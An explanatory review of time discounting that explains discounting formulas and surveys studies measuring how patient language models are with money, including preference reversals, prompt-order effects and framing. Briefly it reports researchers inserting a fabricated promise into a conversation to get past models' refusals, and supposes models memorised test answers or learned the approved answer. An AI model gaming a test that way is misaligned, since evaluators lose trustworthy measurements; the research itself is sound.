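# Context-Dependent Shifts in the Intertemporal Choices of Language Model Agents

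## Choosing between sooner and later rewards

Intertemporal choice is choice between outcomes that arrive at different times. A worker who pays part of this month's wages into a pension makes such a choice, and so does a student who leaves tonight's exercises for tomorrow. The Scottish economist John Rae made it a distinct topic in 1834, when he tried to explain why some nations save and invest more than others. Economists and psychologists have since run many experiments on it. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) is the standard review of this work.

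Researchers now put the same questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) rewrote a human experiment on sooner and later money as text prompts for *CogBench*, a set of tests they ran on 35 models. The answers matter in practice because people also use models as agents, which take actions over several steps, often with tools and on a user's behalf. An agent may move a user's savings or decide which part of a long job to do first. Its choices may also show context-dependent shifts, which are changes that occur when the surroundings of a decision change but the amounts and dates do not. Whether such a shift is a fault depends on what changed in the surroundings.

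### Three discounting formulas

Discounting means giving an outcome less weight because it comes later. The oldest formal version, which Paul Samuelson published in 1937, takes the same proportion off a sum for every period of delay:

V = A·δ^D

Here A is the amount, D the number of periods until it arrives, V its value now, and δ the discount factor, the weight of an outcome one period away relative to the same outcome now. With δ at 0.9 per year, $100 is worth $90 now if it arrives in one year and $81 if it arrives in two. Samuelson himself thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave like this. According to Frederick and colleagues, the formula spread because it was simple and looked like compound interest, and empirical tests played little part.

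Hyperbolic discounting, in the form that the psychologist James Mazur proposed in 1987, fits human choices better:

V = A/(1 + kD)

The rate k sets the curve's steepness, and a higher k means less patience. A sum loses half its value at a delay of 1/k. Unlike on the exponential curve, each further day of delay reduces the remaining value by a smaller percentage than the day before. At k = 0.013 per day, the first day reduces a sum's value by 1.3 percent, and the day after a 100-day wait reduces the remaining value by about 0.6 percent.

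Suppose the offer is $55 today or $75 in 61 days. The two are worth the same when 55 = 75/(1 + 61k), which gives a discount rate k of 20/(55 × 61), or about 0.006 per day. Anyone with a higher k takes the $55. At k = 0.013, the $75 is worth 75/1.793, or about $42, so the chooser takes the money now. At k = 0.004, it is worth about $60, so the chooser waits. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a measured rate of 0.013 as its benchmark for ordinary adults. The highest rate that a standard questionnaire gave for any model tested in the paper was 0.0041.

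An exponential chooser with a δ of roughly 0.995 per day would be indifferent between the same two sums. Over a year, that δ compounds to 0.16, which is far less patient than the daily figure suggests. Neither δ nor k means much without its unit of time.

The third formula adds present bias, an extra weight on outcomes available now. It leaves an immediate outcome at full weight and multiplies everything later by a further factor β, so that the weights on successive periods run

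1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, ...

When β equals 1, this is exponential discounting. When β is below 1, the relative value of two future outcomes changes once the earlier one becomes immediate (Cohen, Ericson et al., 2019, *Measuring Time Preferences*). Seen from today, an outcome in period 2 is worth δ times the same outcome in period 1, but once period 1 arrives, it is worth only βδ times as much. A person can therefore plan to be patient next week and then act impatiently when the week comes, without having learned anything new.

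### Preference reversal

This disagreement appears as a preference reversal, in which an agent chooses the sooner reward when it is immediate but the later one when both are delayed by the same additional time. For example, an agent might choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days. The table gives the present value of each sum under the three formulas, using daily rates.

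| Formula | $100 today | $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days | $110 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.90 | $100.00 | $99.00 | $4.24 | $4.20 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | $100.00 | $91.67 | $14.29 | $15.28 |
| Present bias, β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 | $100.00 | $76.23 | $51.78 | $56.39 |

The exponential chooser takes the $100 both times. With a δ above 0.909, it would take the $110 both times. No value of δ produces a switch, because moving both sums back by thirty days multiplies each value by δ^30, and the factor cancels. The hyperbolic chooser switches to the $110 once the $100 is more than five days away; at five days, both sums have a discounted value of $50. Present bias brings the switch earlier, as soon as the $100 is no longer immediate, because β then applies to both sums.

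A k of 0.2 is very steep, since it halves the value of a sum in five days. With these amounts, any k above 0.1 gives a reversal, while a chooser with a k of 0.013 takes the $110 from either starting date. A researcher would need a premium of about one percent to see that chooser reverse. It would prefer $100 today to $101 tomorrow, which it values at $99.70, but would narrowly prefer $101 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A test with large premiums will therefore find no reversals in a patient chooser, such as a model with a low measured k, whatever the shape of its discount curve.

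In Ainslie and Haendel's *Motives of the Will* (1983), most students and patients changed their choice between a $50 and a $100 prize as the delay to both changed. Most evidence of such reversals comes from answers that people give in one sitting about different dates, which does not by itself show that the same person changes their mind as a date approaches. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen that tested this with snacks. When people chose for the following week, 51 percent of their picks were unhealthy. When the time came and the experimenters let them choose again, 83 percent were unhealthy.

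People show less present bias with money than with work or food and drink. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger let people revise their plans for a tedious task and found clear evidence that they put work off. The same people were much less inconsistent when they allocated cash payments. Cohen and colleagues find across the literature that people discount food and drink more steeply and more hyperbolically than money. Nearly all the questions researchers put to language models concern money.

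### How researchers measure patience

The simplest instrument is the paired choice, such as $20 today or $30 in a week. One answer only puts a bound on the chooser's discount rate, so researchers vary the amounts and delays over many pairs. They may shuffle the pairs or arrange them in a switching list, where one amount rises step by step until the chooser switches to the other option. The indifference point, the amount at which the chooser values both options equally, lies between the amounts just before and after the switch. In *An exploration of relationships between associative and non-associative measures of inhibition*, for example, the later reward was always £1,000 and the immediate one took eight values between £5 and £1,000. The researchers ran the list once upward and once downward at each of five delays, averaged the two switching points and fitted k to the results.

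Presenting the list in both ascending and descending order guards against anchoring. People are more likely to choose $120 next year over $100 now if the first delayed reward they saw was $103 rather than $140. Studies of language models have the same problem whenever earlier questions stay in the prompt.

Some researchers ask people to state the matching amount instead of choosing between pairs. The answers can depend heavily on whether people state the later amount or the sooner one. Frederick and Read asked what sum in thirty years would be as good as $100 today, and the median answer was $10,000, which makes a future dollar worth one cent today. When they asked what sum today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median was $50, or 50 cents per future dollar.

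The 27-item Monetary Choice Questionnaire, usually called the Kirby questionnaire, is the most useful instrument for comparing people and models. Each item is a choice between an immediate sum of $11 to $80 and a larger sum of $25 to $85 after a week to six months. The $55 or $75 pair above is one of the items. Kirby, Petry and Bickel (1999), in *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, gave the questionnaire to 56 heroin users and 60 people of similar age who did not use drugs. Participants had a one-in-six chance of winning a reward they had chosen.

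CamCOPS's *Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ)*, a guide for users of a clinical testing package, explains the scoring, which follows from the hyperbolic formula. Every item has a break-even rate, (later amount − sooner amount)/(sooner amount × delay). Waiting on an item implies a k below that rate, and taking the money now implies a k above it. Someone who waits whenever the break-even rate is 0.016 or more, and never when it is 0.006 or less, gets a k of about 0.0098, the geometric mean of the two rates. When no single k fits every answer, the score is the k that agrees with the most answers. The share of answers that agree with the score measures consistency.

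Because the break-even rates are widely spaced, this scoring can give the same k to models that differ a good deal. It also cannot give a k below the lowest rate. In the nine-item version that *Selective impairment and a positive recognition bias of the facial emotion recognition* describes, the rates run from 0.00016 ($54 today or $55 in 117 days) to about 0.25 ($11 today or $30 in a week), and the full questionnaire covers the same range. A model that waits every time therefore scores 0.00016, however patient it would be with offers that reward waiting less. Counting the delayed choices instead avoids assuming a hyperbola and loses little information. In *Addictive use of digital devices in young children*, that count correlated at −0.98 with the logarithm of k.

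The usual way of calculating a discount rate from paired choices or matching amounts assumes that twice the money is twice as good. If $200 gives a person less than twice the benefit of $100, that person may refuse to wait a year for the doubling without discounting the future steeply, so the calculation can overstate their impatience. One way to avoid this problem is budget allocation, which Andreoni and Sprenger introduced as the "convex time budget". The person divides a budget in any proportion between an earlier and a later date, while the researcher varies the interest that later money earns. The researcher can use the pattern of splits to estimate both the discount factor and how the value of extra money falls, provided that people spend each payment when they get it. This assumption is doubtful. Cohen and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the people who chose an immediate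 cheque over a larger one two weeks later took more than two weeks to cash it.

### What people do with these questions

Several findings about people serve as benchmarks for models. One is the magnitude effect, in which people discount small sums more steeply than large ones. In a 1981 study by the economist Richard Thaler, respondents were on average indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, between $250 and $350, and between $3,000 and $4,000. The corresponding annual discount rates are 139, 34 and 29 percent.

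People also value the same delay differently depending on whether they are asked to remove it or accept it. George Loewenstein found that people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay $54 on average to have it at once, while those who expected it at once wanted $126 to wait a year.

Implied annual discount rates also fall as the delay gets longer. Thaler's respondents wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years instead of $15 now, which imply annual rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. Researchers usually read this as evidence for hyperbolic discounting, but Daniel Read offers another explanation. He found that people discounted more in total over three consecutive eight-month intervals than over the same two years as a whole, and that their rates for the three intervals were about equal. On his account, how much people discount depends on how finely the question divides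 the time, and the rate need not decline at all.

Discount rates also vary widely between people and between studies. The heroin users in the study by Kirby and colleagues had discount rates twice those of the comparison group. Across the studies that Frederick and colleagues collected, annual rates ran from −6 percent to infinity, and the range had not narrowed over a quarter-century of publications. Since there is no single human level of patience, a claim that a model is "more patient than people" holds only for the instrument and sample used in the comparison.

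### What a preference is when nobody gets paid

A language model that picks "$75 in 61 days" receives nothing in 61 days. Frederick and colleagues distinguish time discounting, which covers every reason for caring less about a later outcome, from time preference, which is the preference for having a benefit now over having the same benefit later. Questionnaire answers cannot show that a model has a time preference, because they don't show that it benefits at any date. They can show that, over many offers, the model's choices vary with the amounts and delays in a way that a formula with a particular k or δ describes. Here, "preference" refers to this regularity and does not imply anything about feelings.

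Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that a model whose answer flips when the options change places or labels is responding to how the options are presented, not expressing a preference. Researchers who study people use a comparable check. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* included three trap questions in which the smaller sum also came later, and excluded anyone who chose the smaller sum more than once.

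Cohen and colleagues see little evidence that people choose differently when the payments are real. In one experiment, discount rates from real and hypothetical choices correlated at 0.92, although such experiments had only 20 to 40 participants each. These findings apply only partly to models. A person answering a hypothetical question can draw on experience with real money, and a researcher can pay them and compare the results. The nearest equivalent for a model is to observe it as an agent, when its choices change a user's balance or the state of a task. But an agent may end up with the smaller, earlier reward because it failed to plan ahead rather than because it favors the present.

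A low k can also come from calculating returns. Someone who can borrow and lend freely should compare each offer with the market interest rate and take whichever is worth more, however patient they are. Waiting two months for $75 instead of taking $55 now earns a 36 percent return. Even the lowest-paying Kirby items return about 6 percent a year, so an investor with a 5 percent savings account would choose the later reward on all 27 items and get the lowest possible k. Most people do not answer this way, but a model trained on a great deal of financial advice might, and its k would then reflect that calculation instead of patience.

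### Warranted and unwarranted shifts

People have good reasons to want money sooner. They may have a bill due this week or expect to be richer later and need the money less. Inflation may also erode the later sum, or the payer may default. Krupka and Stephens, whose work Cohen and colleagues review, followed the answers of 1,194 people from 1972 to 1974. Households demanded a smaller return for waiting after their finances improved, and the average return they demanded rose by 35 percentage points over a period of changing inflation and tightening budgets. Krupka and Stephens concluded that people's circumstances had changed but their underlying patience probably had not. Hunger and strong emotion can also change choices, but it is harder to tell whether they give people a reason to choose differently or merely influence them.

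A context-dependent shift is warranted when it responds to a relevant fact. In a clear example, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. With no deadline in the prompt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took the ten-year sum 94 percent of the time. When the prompt set a deadline of one, two or five years, the model took the six-month sum every time. The amounts and payment dates were the same, but the larger sum would now arrive too late to be useful.

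The same experiment gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model that anyone can download, the offer with a two-year deadline in pairs of prompts, one listing the six-month sum first and the other listing it second. The model's choice changed in every pair. This shift was unwarranted, because the order of the options carries no information about money or time.

A shift is "warranted" if it fits the facts, regardless of how the model arrived at it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models applied a crude rule, choosing the sooner reward for any deadline under ten years and the later one from ten years on, which happens to give the right answer for these dates. In other cases, the label is hard to apply because the facts are unclear. If a user writes that they are frightened about money, an agent that moves toward the sooner payment is right if the user's bank account is empty,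 but probably wrong if they are only having a bad evening.

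## How patient language models are when asked about money

The first studies of how language models value delayed money found them much less patient than people, while the newest find them several times more patient. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 discounted dollars at 119 percent a year, compared with 4 to 30 percent for people in earlier experiments. In 2026, Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave four models the Kirby questionnaire. One had a discount rate (k) of 0.0025 per day and the other three had 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for the people in Kirby's sample who did not use drugs. The later study used different models, but also different questions, delays and human comparison groups.

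### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Goli and Singh told each model to answer as a survey participant who earned tokens. Every question offered 1,000 tokens in one month or a larger amount one to 36 months later. Because neither reward was immediate, present bias could not affect the answers. The researchers combined nine delays with seven annual interest rates, from 5 to 200 percent, to make 63 offers, and presented them in 22 languages. They asked GPT-3.5 each question 100 times and GPT-4 ten times; GPT-4 cost about 30 times as much. Half of the runs listed the later reward first. The models sometimes replied that an AI has no preferences, so the researchers added a message to the conversation in which the model appeared to promise to take part.

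GPT-3.5 took the later reward in 22 percent of its answers and GPT-4 in 16 percent. GPT-4 chose the later reward more often as the interest rate rose. GPT-3.5 did not, even though the reward for waiting three years rose from 1,157 tokens at the lowest rate to 27,000 at the highest. It could tell amounts apart to some degree. When both rewards came on the same date, it picked the larger one 74 percent of the time, though anyone who understood the question would always do so. Goli and Singh call GPT-3.5's preferences lexicographic, meaning that it chooses by date and considers the amount only when the dates are equal. No standard discounting formula produces this pattern, so they estimated discount rates only for GPT-4.

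When the amounts were in tokens, GPT-4's estimated discount rates were between about 170 and 220 percent a year, which is a yearly δ of 0.31 to 0.37. The rate fell to 119 percent (a δ of 0.46) with dollars in English and to 129 percent with kroner in Danish. Two studies of Danes had found rates of 25 and 28 percent.

The choice of languages tested whether models are more patient in languages that don't require speakers to mark the future. English speakers usually have to use "will" or "going to", while German speakers can say the equivalent of "I go to the cinema tomorrow". Earlier economic research had linked languages like German to more saving. GPT-4 fitted this pattern, with a rate of 172 to 195 percent in the ten languages with weak future marking and 195 to 221 percent in the other twelve. But the differences between individual languages were much larger. GPT-4 chose the later reward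 29 percent of the time in Malay and 5 percent in Russian, and the ranking of the languages changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT also translated the prompts itself, so some of the variation may come from the wording. Whatever the cause, the shift is unwarranted, because a user who writes in Russian has no less reason to wait than one who writes in Malay.

### The same models with other questions

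In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) tested the same June 2023 version of GPT-4 along with eight other models. The models chose between $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years and an immediate sum of $0 to $1,000. Each model answered each of the 217 combinations 100 times. For each delay, the researchers took the immediate sum at which a model's answers split evenly as its indifference point, then fitted k to these points.

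The analysis included only models that passed a competence test, which required them to value money less as the delay grew and to choose some money over none. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro passed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two of Meta's Llama 2 models failed because they sometimes chose $0 now over money later. The three models that passed all discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 study with the same design, which agrees with Goli and Singh's result for GPT-4.

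The *CogBench* scores do not agree with it. Coda-Forno and colleagues used 10 to 13 questions from a large international study, such as $500 now or $550 in 12 months, and scored the answers from 0 for always waiting to 19 for never waiting. GPT-4 scored close to the average person. OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 and Anthropic's Claude were more far-sighted than the average person, and Google's text-bison was much less so. The raw version of Llama 2 70B was also short-sighted, while the version Meta had trained further for conversation was far-sighted. The score is rough because it includes questions about paying money as well as receiving it, and up to four of its points come from anomalies such as preference reversals. Each model's earlier answers also stayed in the prompt, which could have anchored its later ones.

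The effect of the test method is even clearer with GPT-3.5. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo divide 100 points between a reward today and a reward one month later. Each run had 25 tasks with different exchange rates and was scored for consistency, with 1 meaning that no answers contradicted one another. Two answers would contradict each other if the model chose one split over another that was available, then did the opposite in a later task. The model averaged 0.997 over 100 runs, and people who did the same tasks averaged 0.985. The model's allocations also followed the exchange rates closely, so it was not just dividing the points in half.

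The fitted weights implied that a reward in one month was worth 98 percent of the same reward today to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 95 percent to the people. By this measure, the model was orderly and slightly more patient than people, though Goli and Singh found in the same year that it ignored interest rates.

When Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, without changing any budget, the consistency score fell to 0.884 and the correlation between relative prices and allocations weakened from −0.97 to −0.12. When the model instead had to pick one of 11 ready-made splits, which is closer to the kind of choice Goli and Singh used, the score fell to 0.908 and the correlation weakened to −0.50. People's scores also fell, but by less. The 98 percent figure therefore describes GPT-3.5 Turbo under one version of the task, and Chen and colleagues declined to estimate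 preferences under the other versions.

Different measures of patience also give inconsistent results for people, though less so than for language models. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025) compared people in the United States and Japan and found a correlation of only −0.34 between the discount rate k from the Kirby questionnaire and a separate measure of willingness to wait.

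### The 2026 questionnaire results

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the Kirby questionnaire to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and to two commercial models that they list only as Claude and Gemini. The Qwen models answered "now" or "later" in the role of a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. The table converts these results and those of Goli and Singh to a common unit, today's value of $100 received in 180 days. Both studies used delays of about that length.

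| Chooser | Measured rate | $100 in 180 days is worth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, dollars, 2023 | 119% a year | $68 |
| People in the dollar studies that Goli and Singh cite | 4% to 30% a year | $88 to $98 |
| Qwen3-4B, Kirby questionnaire | k = 0.0025 | $69 |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini, Kirby questionnaire | k = 0.0016 | $78 |
| People who did not use drugs, Kirby questionnaire | k = 0.013 | $30 |

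GPT-4 and Qwen3-4B give almost the same value, but the two groups of people they are compared with differ greatly. Small sums and immediate payment both make people less patient, and the Kirby questionnaire uses both. So much of the apparent change from models being less patient than people to being more patient comes from the comparison groups.

Goli and Singh offered GPT-4 larger sums, none of them immediate, so their results don't establish that it was as patient as Qwen3-4B. If small, immediate sums affected GPT-4 as they affect people, its k on the Kirby questionnaire would be well above 0.0025, and the newer models would be more patient than GPT-4. Someone would have to give one model both tests to find out.

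Models that calculated returns correctly would have waited on every item and scored lower. A chooser with a k of 0.0016 takes $80 today over $85 in 157 days, even though waiting would return about 15 percent a year.

The range of delays matters too, since a k of 0.0016 per day is equivalent to an annual rate of 58 percent over a one-year delay but only 21 percent over a ten-year delay. Differences in delay cannot explain the results of Ross and colleagues, who used the longest delays and still found that models discounted more steeply than people who had faced the same delays.

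### Searching for the switching point

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the indifference point on each of the 27 items. They kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the answer changed. Each of these points, which they call decision boundaries, gives a separate value of k.

Qwen3-4B had a boundary on 26 of the 27 items. The median k was 0.018, which makes $100 in 180 days worth $24 now. With the same persona and delays, the model is therefore more patient than Kirby's participants by one method and less patient by the other. A hyperbolic chooser would have the same k on every item, but the model's k varied across items and reached 0.657. The model would produce such a spread if it ignored the delay and always demanded about the same premium. A fixed premium of 50 percent, for example, means a k of 0.07 for a one-week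 wait and 0.003 for a six-month wait.

For Qwen3-8B, the search found only eight boundaries. Extreme present bias cannot explain all 19 missing ones, although Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat a missing boundary as a sign of it. The model's questionnaire score implies that it chose to wait on at least 16 of the original items, and a model that waits for a modest premium should also wait for 20 times the money. So on at least eight of the items without a boundary, the model either waited at every amount in the search or turned down a larger sum after accepting a smaller one.

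### Step-by-step reasoning

When Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to think step by step and explain its decision before choosing, it took the later reward in 34.5 percent of its answers, up from 16 percent. Its choices also followed the interest rate more closely. Its discount rate with tokens fell to between 121 and 147 percent a year, which was closer to the human figures but still above them.

Qwen3-4B shifted in the opposite direction with a short passage of reasoning before each answer. Its number of boundaries dropped from 26 to 10 because it chose the immediate sum on most items, whatever the alternative. It took $31 today over $620 in a week, which implies a k above 2.7, more than a thousand times its questionnaire score.

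In Qwen3-8B, the larger model, reasoning raised the number of boundaries from 8 to 12, so the model responded to the amounts on more items. The median k fell only slightly, from 0.057 to 0.046, and the mean hardly changed, so the model did not become clearly more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also report "paradoxical patience" in this model, but that result comes from prompts in which it played a heroin user in treatment.

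The models' stated reasons do not explain why the effects differ. GPT-4 cited risk, other uses for the money and urgent needs. Qwen3-4B gave similar reasons: immediate access, missed opportunities and, when the alternative was $85 in seven days, inflation. Some of its reasoning had no visible connection to its answer. In one run, again with the heroin-user persona, it chose between $47 today and a larger sum in 160 days. It argued for the $47 in nearly identical words whether the larger sum was $924 or $925, but answered "now" at $924 and "later" at $925.

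Reasoning also cannot explain the steep discounting that Ross and colleagues found, because the models they tested gave a reason only after answering.

### Noise and memorised answers

Language models normally pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. This randomness explains little of the conflict. Ross and colleagues repeated their tests at temperature zero, which removes nearly all of it, and no model changed its strategy significantly. Chen and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1 and got about the same consistency scores. Qwen3-4B's scattered boundaries came from a run with no randomness, so repeating the same questions would not have made the boundaries agree.

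Memorisation is harder to rule out. Researchers have used the same 27 Kirby items since 1999, and *CogBench* generates new problems for every task except the one on delayed money. Ross and colleagues changed the wording of the original experiments but still could not rule out that their models had learned the answers from published studies.

The models' k on the Kirby questionnaire is far below 0.013, roughly the value we would expect if they were repeating what people usually answer. They might instead have learned that patience is the approved answer on a well-known test. Qwen3-4B looked patient on the original items and much less so when the amounts changed, which is consistent with that explanation but equally consistent with a model that responds poorly to delays. A better test would use new items with the same break-even rates as the old ones, so that only a model that had memorised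 the questionnaire would answer the two sets differently.

### When a fitted k means nothing

Software can fit a k to any set of answers, but k describes a model's patience only if the model waits more often when the later sum is larger and less often when the delay is longer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) measured how often models waited at different delays and premiums, using sums of about $25, $55 and $85, close to those in the Kirby questionnaire. Most of the models, including several that reason before they answer, did not show this pattern. Qwen3-4B was among the weaker ones, which is another reason to doubt its k of 0.0025.

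The Kirby consistency score does not detect this problem. Qwen3-4B scored 89 percent, not far below the 96 percent of Kirby's participants, but a model that always answered "later" or always answered "now" would score 100 percent. Passing a competence test does not guarantee a good fit either. In the study by Ross and colleagues, the hyperbolic curve explained 99 percent of the variation in GPT-4's indifference points but only 57 percent in Gemini 1.0 Pro's, so a single k summarizes GPT-4's choices reasonably well but Gemini's poorly.

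Researchers often exclude the models that fail. Ross and colleagues dropped six of their nine. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted a hyperbolic curve to GPT-4o and excluded models without consistent curves from its main analysis. This is sound practice, but it means published discount rates describe the more orderly models rather than language models in general.

### Newer models

The best evidence that newer models are more patient comes from giving the same test to successive versions of one product. *EconEvals* (2025) had models choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, then estimated the annual interest rate that best fit each model's choices. With a one-year delay, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's choices implied a lower rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and were more consistent. However, a model's age doesn't reliably predict its patience across companies, and in *CogBench*, text-davinci-003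 was more far-sighted than its successor, GPT-4.

The most informative results for models released in 2026 come from Rios-Sialer and colleagues, who asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with no deadline in the prompt. When the later sum was $100,000, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose it 62.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 81 percent of the time. Both always chose the later sum when it was $300,000 or $500,000. Choosing the $100,000 means accepting a return of about 18 percent a year, which requires a k below 0.0015. These two models therefore look at least as patient as the Kirby results suggest, and unlike GPT-3.5, they responded to the size of the reward. However, three amounts and one pair of dates are too few to fit a curve.

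Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year sum in 94 percent of the prompts that listed the six-month sum first and in 17 percent of those that listed it second. Its overall rate of 55 percent is therefore weak evidence of moderate patience.

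## How the dates, amounts and wording of the options change the choice

Most of the experiments described so far kept the date of the sooner reward fixed, so they cannot show whether a model has present bias. The Kirby questionnaire, for example, always offers the smaller sum today. The direct test is to delay both rewards by the same amount of time and see whether the choice changes.

### Moving both rewards into the future

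Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for preference reversal. Each prompt contained two choices: $100 today or $110 tomorrow, and $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. In 100 runs, GPT-4 never reversed its preference, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed in every run and Llama 3 70B in 93. In every reversal, the model took the $100 today but chose to wait the extra day for $110 when both payments were a month away.

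Random answering could not produce rates this high. A model that ignored the dates and chose the sooner reward with the same probability p in each pair would make this reversal in p(1 − p) of its runs, or at most 25 percent, and the opposite reversal equally often. A preference for the first option could not produce these rates either. The sooner reward was always option A, so a model that always picked the first option would never have reversed.

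A more serious problem is that the model may have recognized the example. Bini and colleagues took the two pairs from the 2002 review by Frederick and colleagues, which uses them to illustrate hyperbolic discounting. A model that recognized them could repeat the answer people are said to give. Putting both pairs in one prompt makes this easier, even though the instructions told the model to treat them separately.

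The amounts also make hyperbolic discounting an unlikely explanation. A hyperbolic discounter would reverse on these pairs only if its k were above 0.1 per day, which would make $100 in 180 days worth about $5 at most. Present bias can produce the same reversals with much weaker discounting. If δ is close to 1, any β below about 0.91 is enough, so a model could reverse even if it were patient about everything except rewards available today.

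The same arithmetic shows how to test a patient model. If the later reward is larger by a proportion r and comes d days after the sooner one, a hyperbolic chooser takes the sooner reward today only if d/r is greater than 1/k. It switches to the later reward once both are delayed by more than d/r − 1/k days. For the pairs that Bini and colleagues used, d/r is only 10. At a k of 0.0016, a typical Kirby score for a model, 1/k is 625, so the model would take the $110 every time. A better test would offer $1,000 today or $1,200 in 180 days, which makes d/r 900. The model should take the $1,000, then switch to the $1,200 once both payments are delayed by more than 275 days.

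The large recent models also gave more human-like answers than older or smaller ones, but this result pools the reversal question with five others that aren't about time. Across all six, the large recent models gave the rational answer 23 percentage points less often than their predecessors and 33 points less often than smaller models of the same generation. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, but GPT-4 also had such training and never reversed.

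Telling the models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 points, again across all six questions. Expected utility weighs uncertain outcomes by their probability and does not specify how to treat dates, so the instruction gave the models little help with this question. An instruction to treat a one-day wait the same way whenever it occurs would have been more direct.

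Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) found weaker effects in an earlier survey of 30 cognitive biases, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They had 20 models answer two versions of a management decision in separate calls, using 1,000 such pairs for each bias, and scored the shift between the two answers from −1 to 1. For instance, a move from 4 to 3 on a seven-point scale scores 0.25. The average for hyperbolic discounting was 0.24, the tenth highest of the 30 biases.

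Scores ranged from 0.00 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.80 for Phi-3.5, a small model from Microsoft. Llama 3.2 1B failed to choose any option in a third of all its tests, so its zero is not a sign of good judgment. Model size had no consistent effect. GPT-4o scored 0.22 and GPT-4o mini 0.03, but in Google's Gemma 2 family the smaller model scored 0.35 and the larger one 0.18.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, which appears in both studies, reversed every time on the textbook pair but scored only 0.15 in the management scenarios, below the average. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but we would expect this gap if the wording of the famous textbook pair caused some of the model's reversals.

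### Curves from choices that always include "now"

*Utility Engineering* measured the shape of models' discount curves. Each model chose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times that amount after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay of n months, the researchers estimated the multiple M(n) at which the model was indifferent between the two options. The reciprocal, 1/M(n), is the weight the model gives to money n months away. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's weights closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. As models got larger, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit worsened.

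These results don't show that GPT-4o would reverse its preferences, because the model never chose between two future dates. For a hyperbolic curve, M(n) = 1 + kn, which is also the formula for simple interest. A model that applied 5 percent simple interest per month of waiting would therefore produce a perfect hyperbola even if it didn't treat the present as special.

If k is 0.05 per month, a true hyperbolic chooser and a simple-interest chooser both need at least $1,600 in 12 months to give up $1,000 now. If both payments are moved 12 months later, the hyperbolic chooser needs only 2.2/1.6 times as much, or $1,375. The simple-interest chooser still needs $1,600, because the wait between the two payments is still 12 months. Both therefore refuse $1,500 when the $1,000 is immediate, but the hyperbolic chooser accepts it when both payments are a year later, while the simple-interest chooser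 still refuses.

Daniel Read's explanation of human discounting, in which the length of the interval matters but its starting date does not, makes the same prediction as the simple-interest rule. Ross and colleagues and *EconEvals* also used an immediate reward in every choice, so their data cannot show which explanation is correct.

*Utility Engineering* also concludes that hyperbolic discounting implies larger models "place considerable weight on future value." This is true only relative to an exponential curve that starts out equally steep. If a hyperbolic discounter and an exponential discounter both value $1,000 in 12 months at $500 today, the hyperbolic one values $1,000 in five years at $167 and the exponential one at $31.

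The shape of a discount curve does not determine how much weight the future gets. A hyperbolic chooser with a k of 1 per month values $1,000 in five years at $16, while an exponential chooser with a monthly δ of 0.99 values it at $547. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, GPT-4's discounting was closely hyperbolic, and it was less patient than people. To support a claim about a model's patience, researchers would need the fitted k or the discount weights themselves.

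### Amounts, signs and zeros

Changing the amounts or how they are described also affects people's patience. The preprint *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* tested models for four of these effects and found three.

| Effect | Example of the change | What people do | Do the models do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | From $20 or $30 to $2,000 or $3,000 | Wait more often for larger sums | Yes |
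| Sign | From receiving money to paying it | Discount payments less than gains | Yes |
| Hidden zero | From "$5 today" to "$5 today and $0 in two weeks" | Wait more often when the zero is visible | Yes |
| Decimal | From $11.00 to $11.72 | Wait more often when the cents are not zero | No |

Only the hidden-zero effect is a context-dependent shift in the strict sense, because the others change the amounts. *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect*, a study of people, similarly notes that stating the zero changes only how the options present the information, not the decision itself. The hidden-zero effect is also the clearest case of an unwarranted shift, since anyone who reads "$5 today" already knows that the option pays nothing in two weeks.

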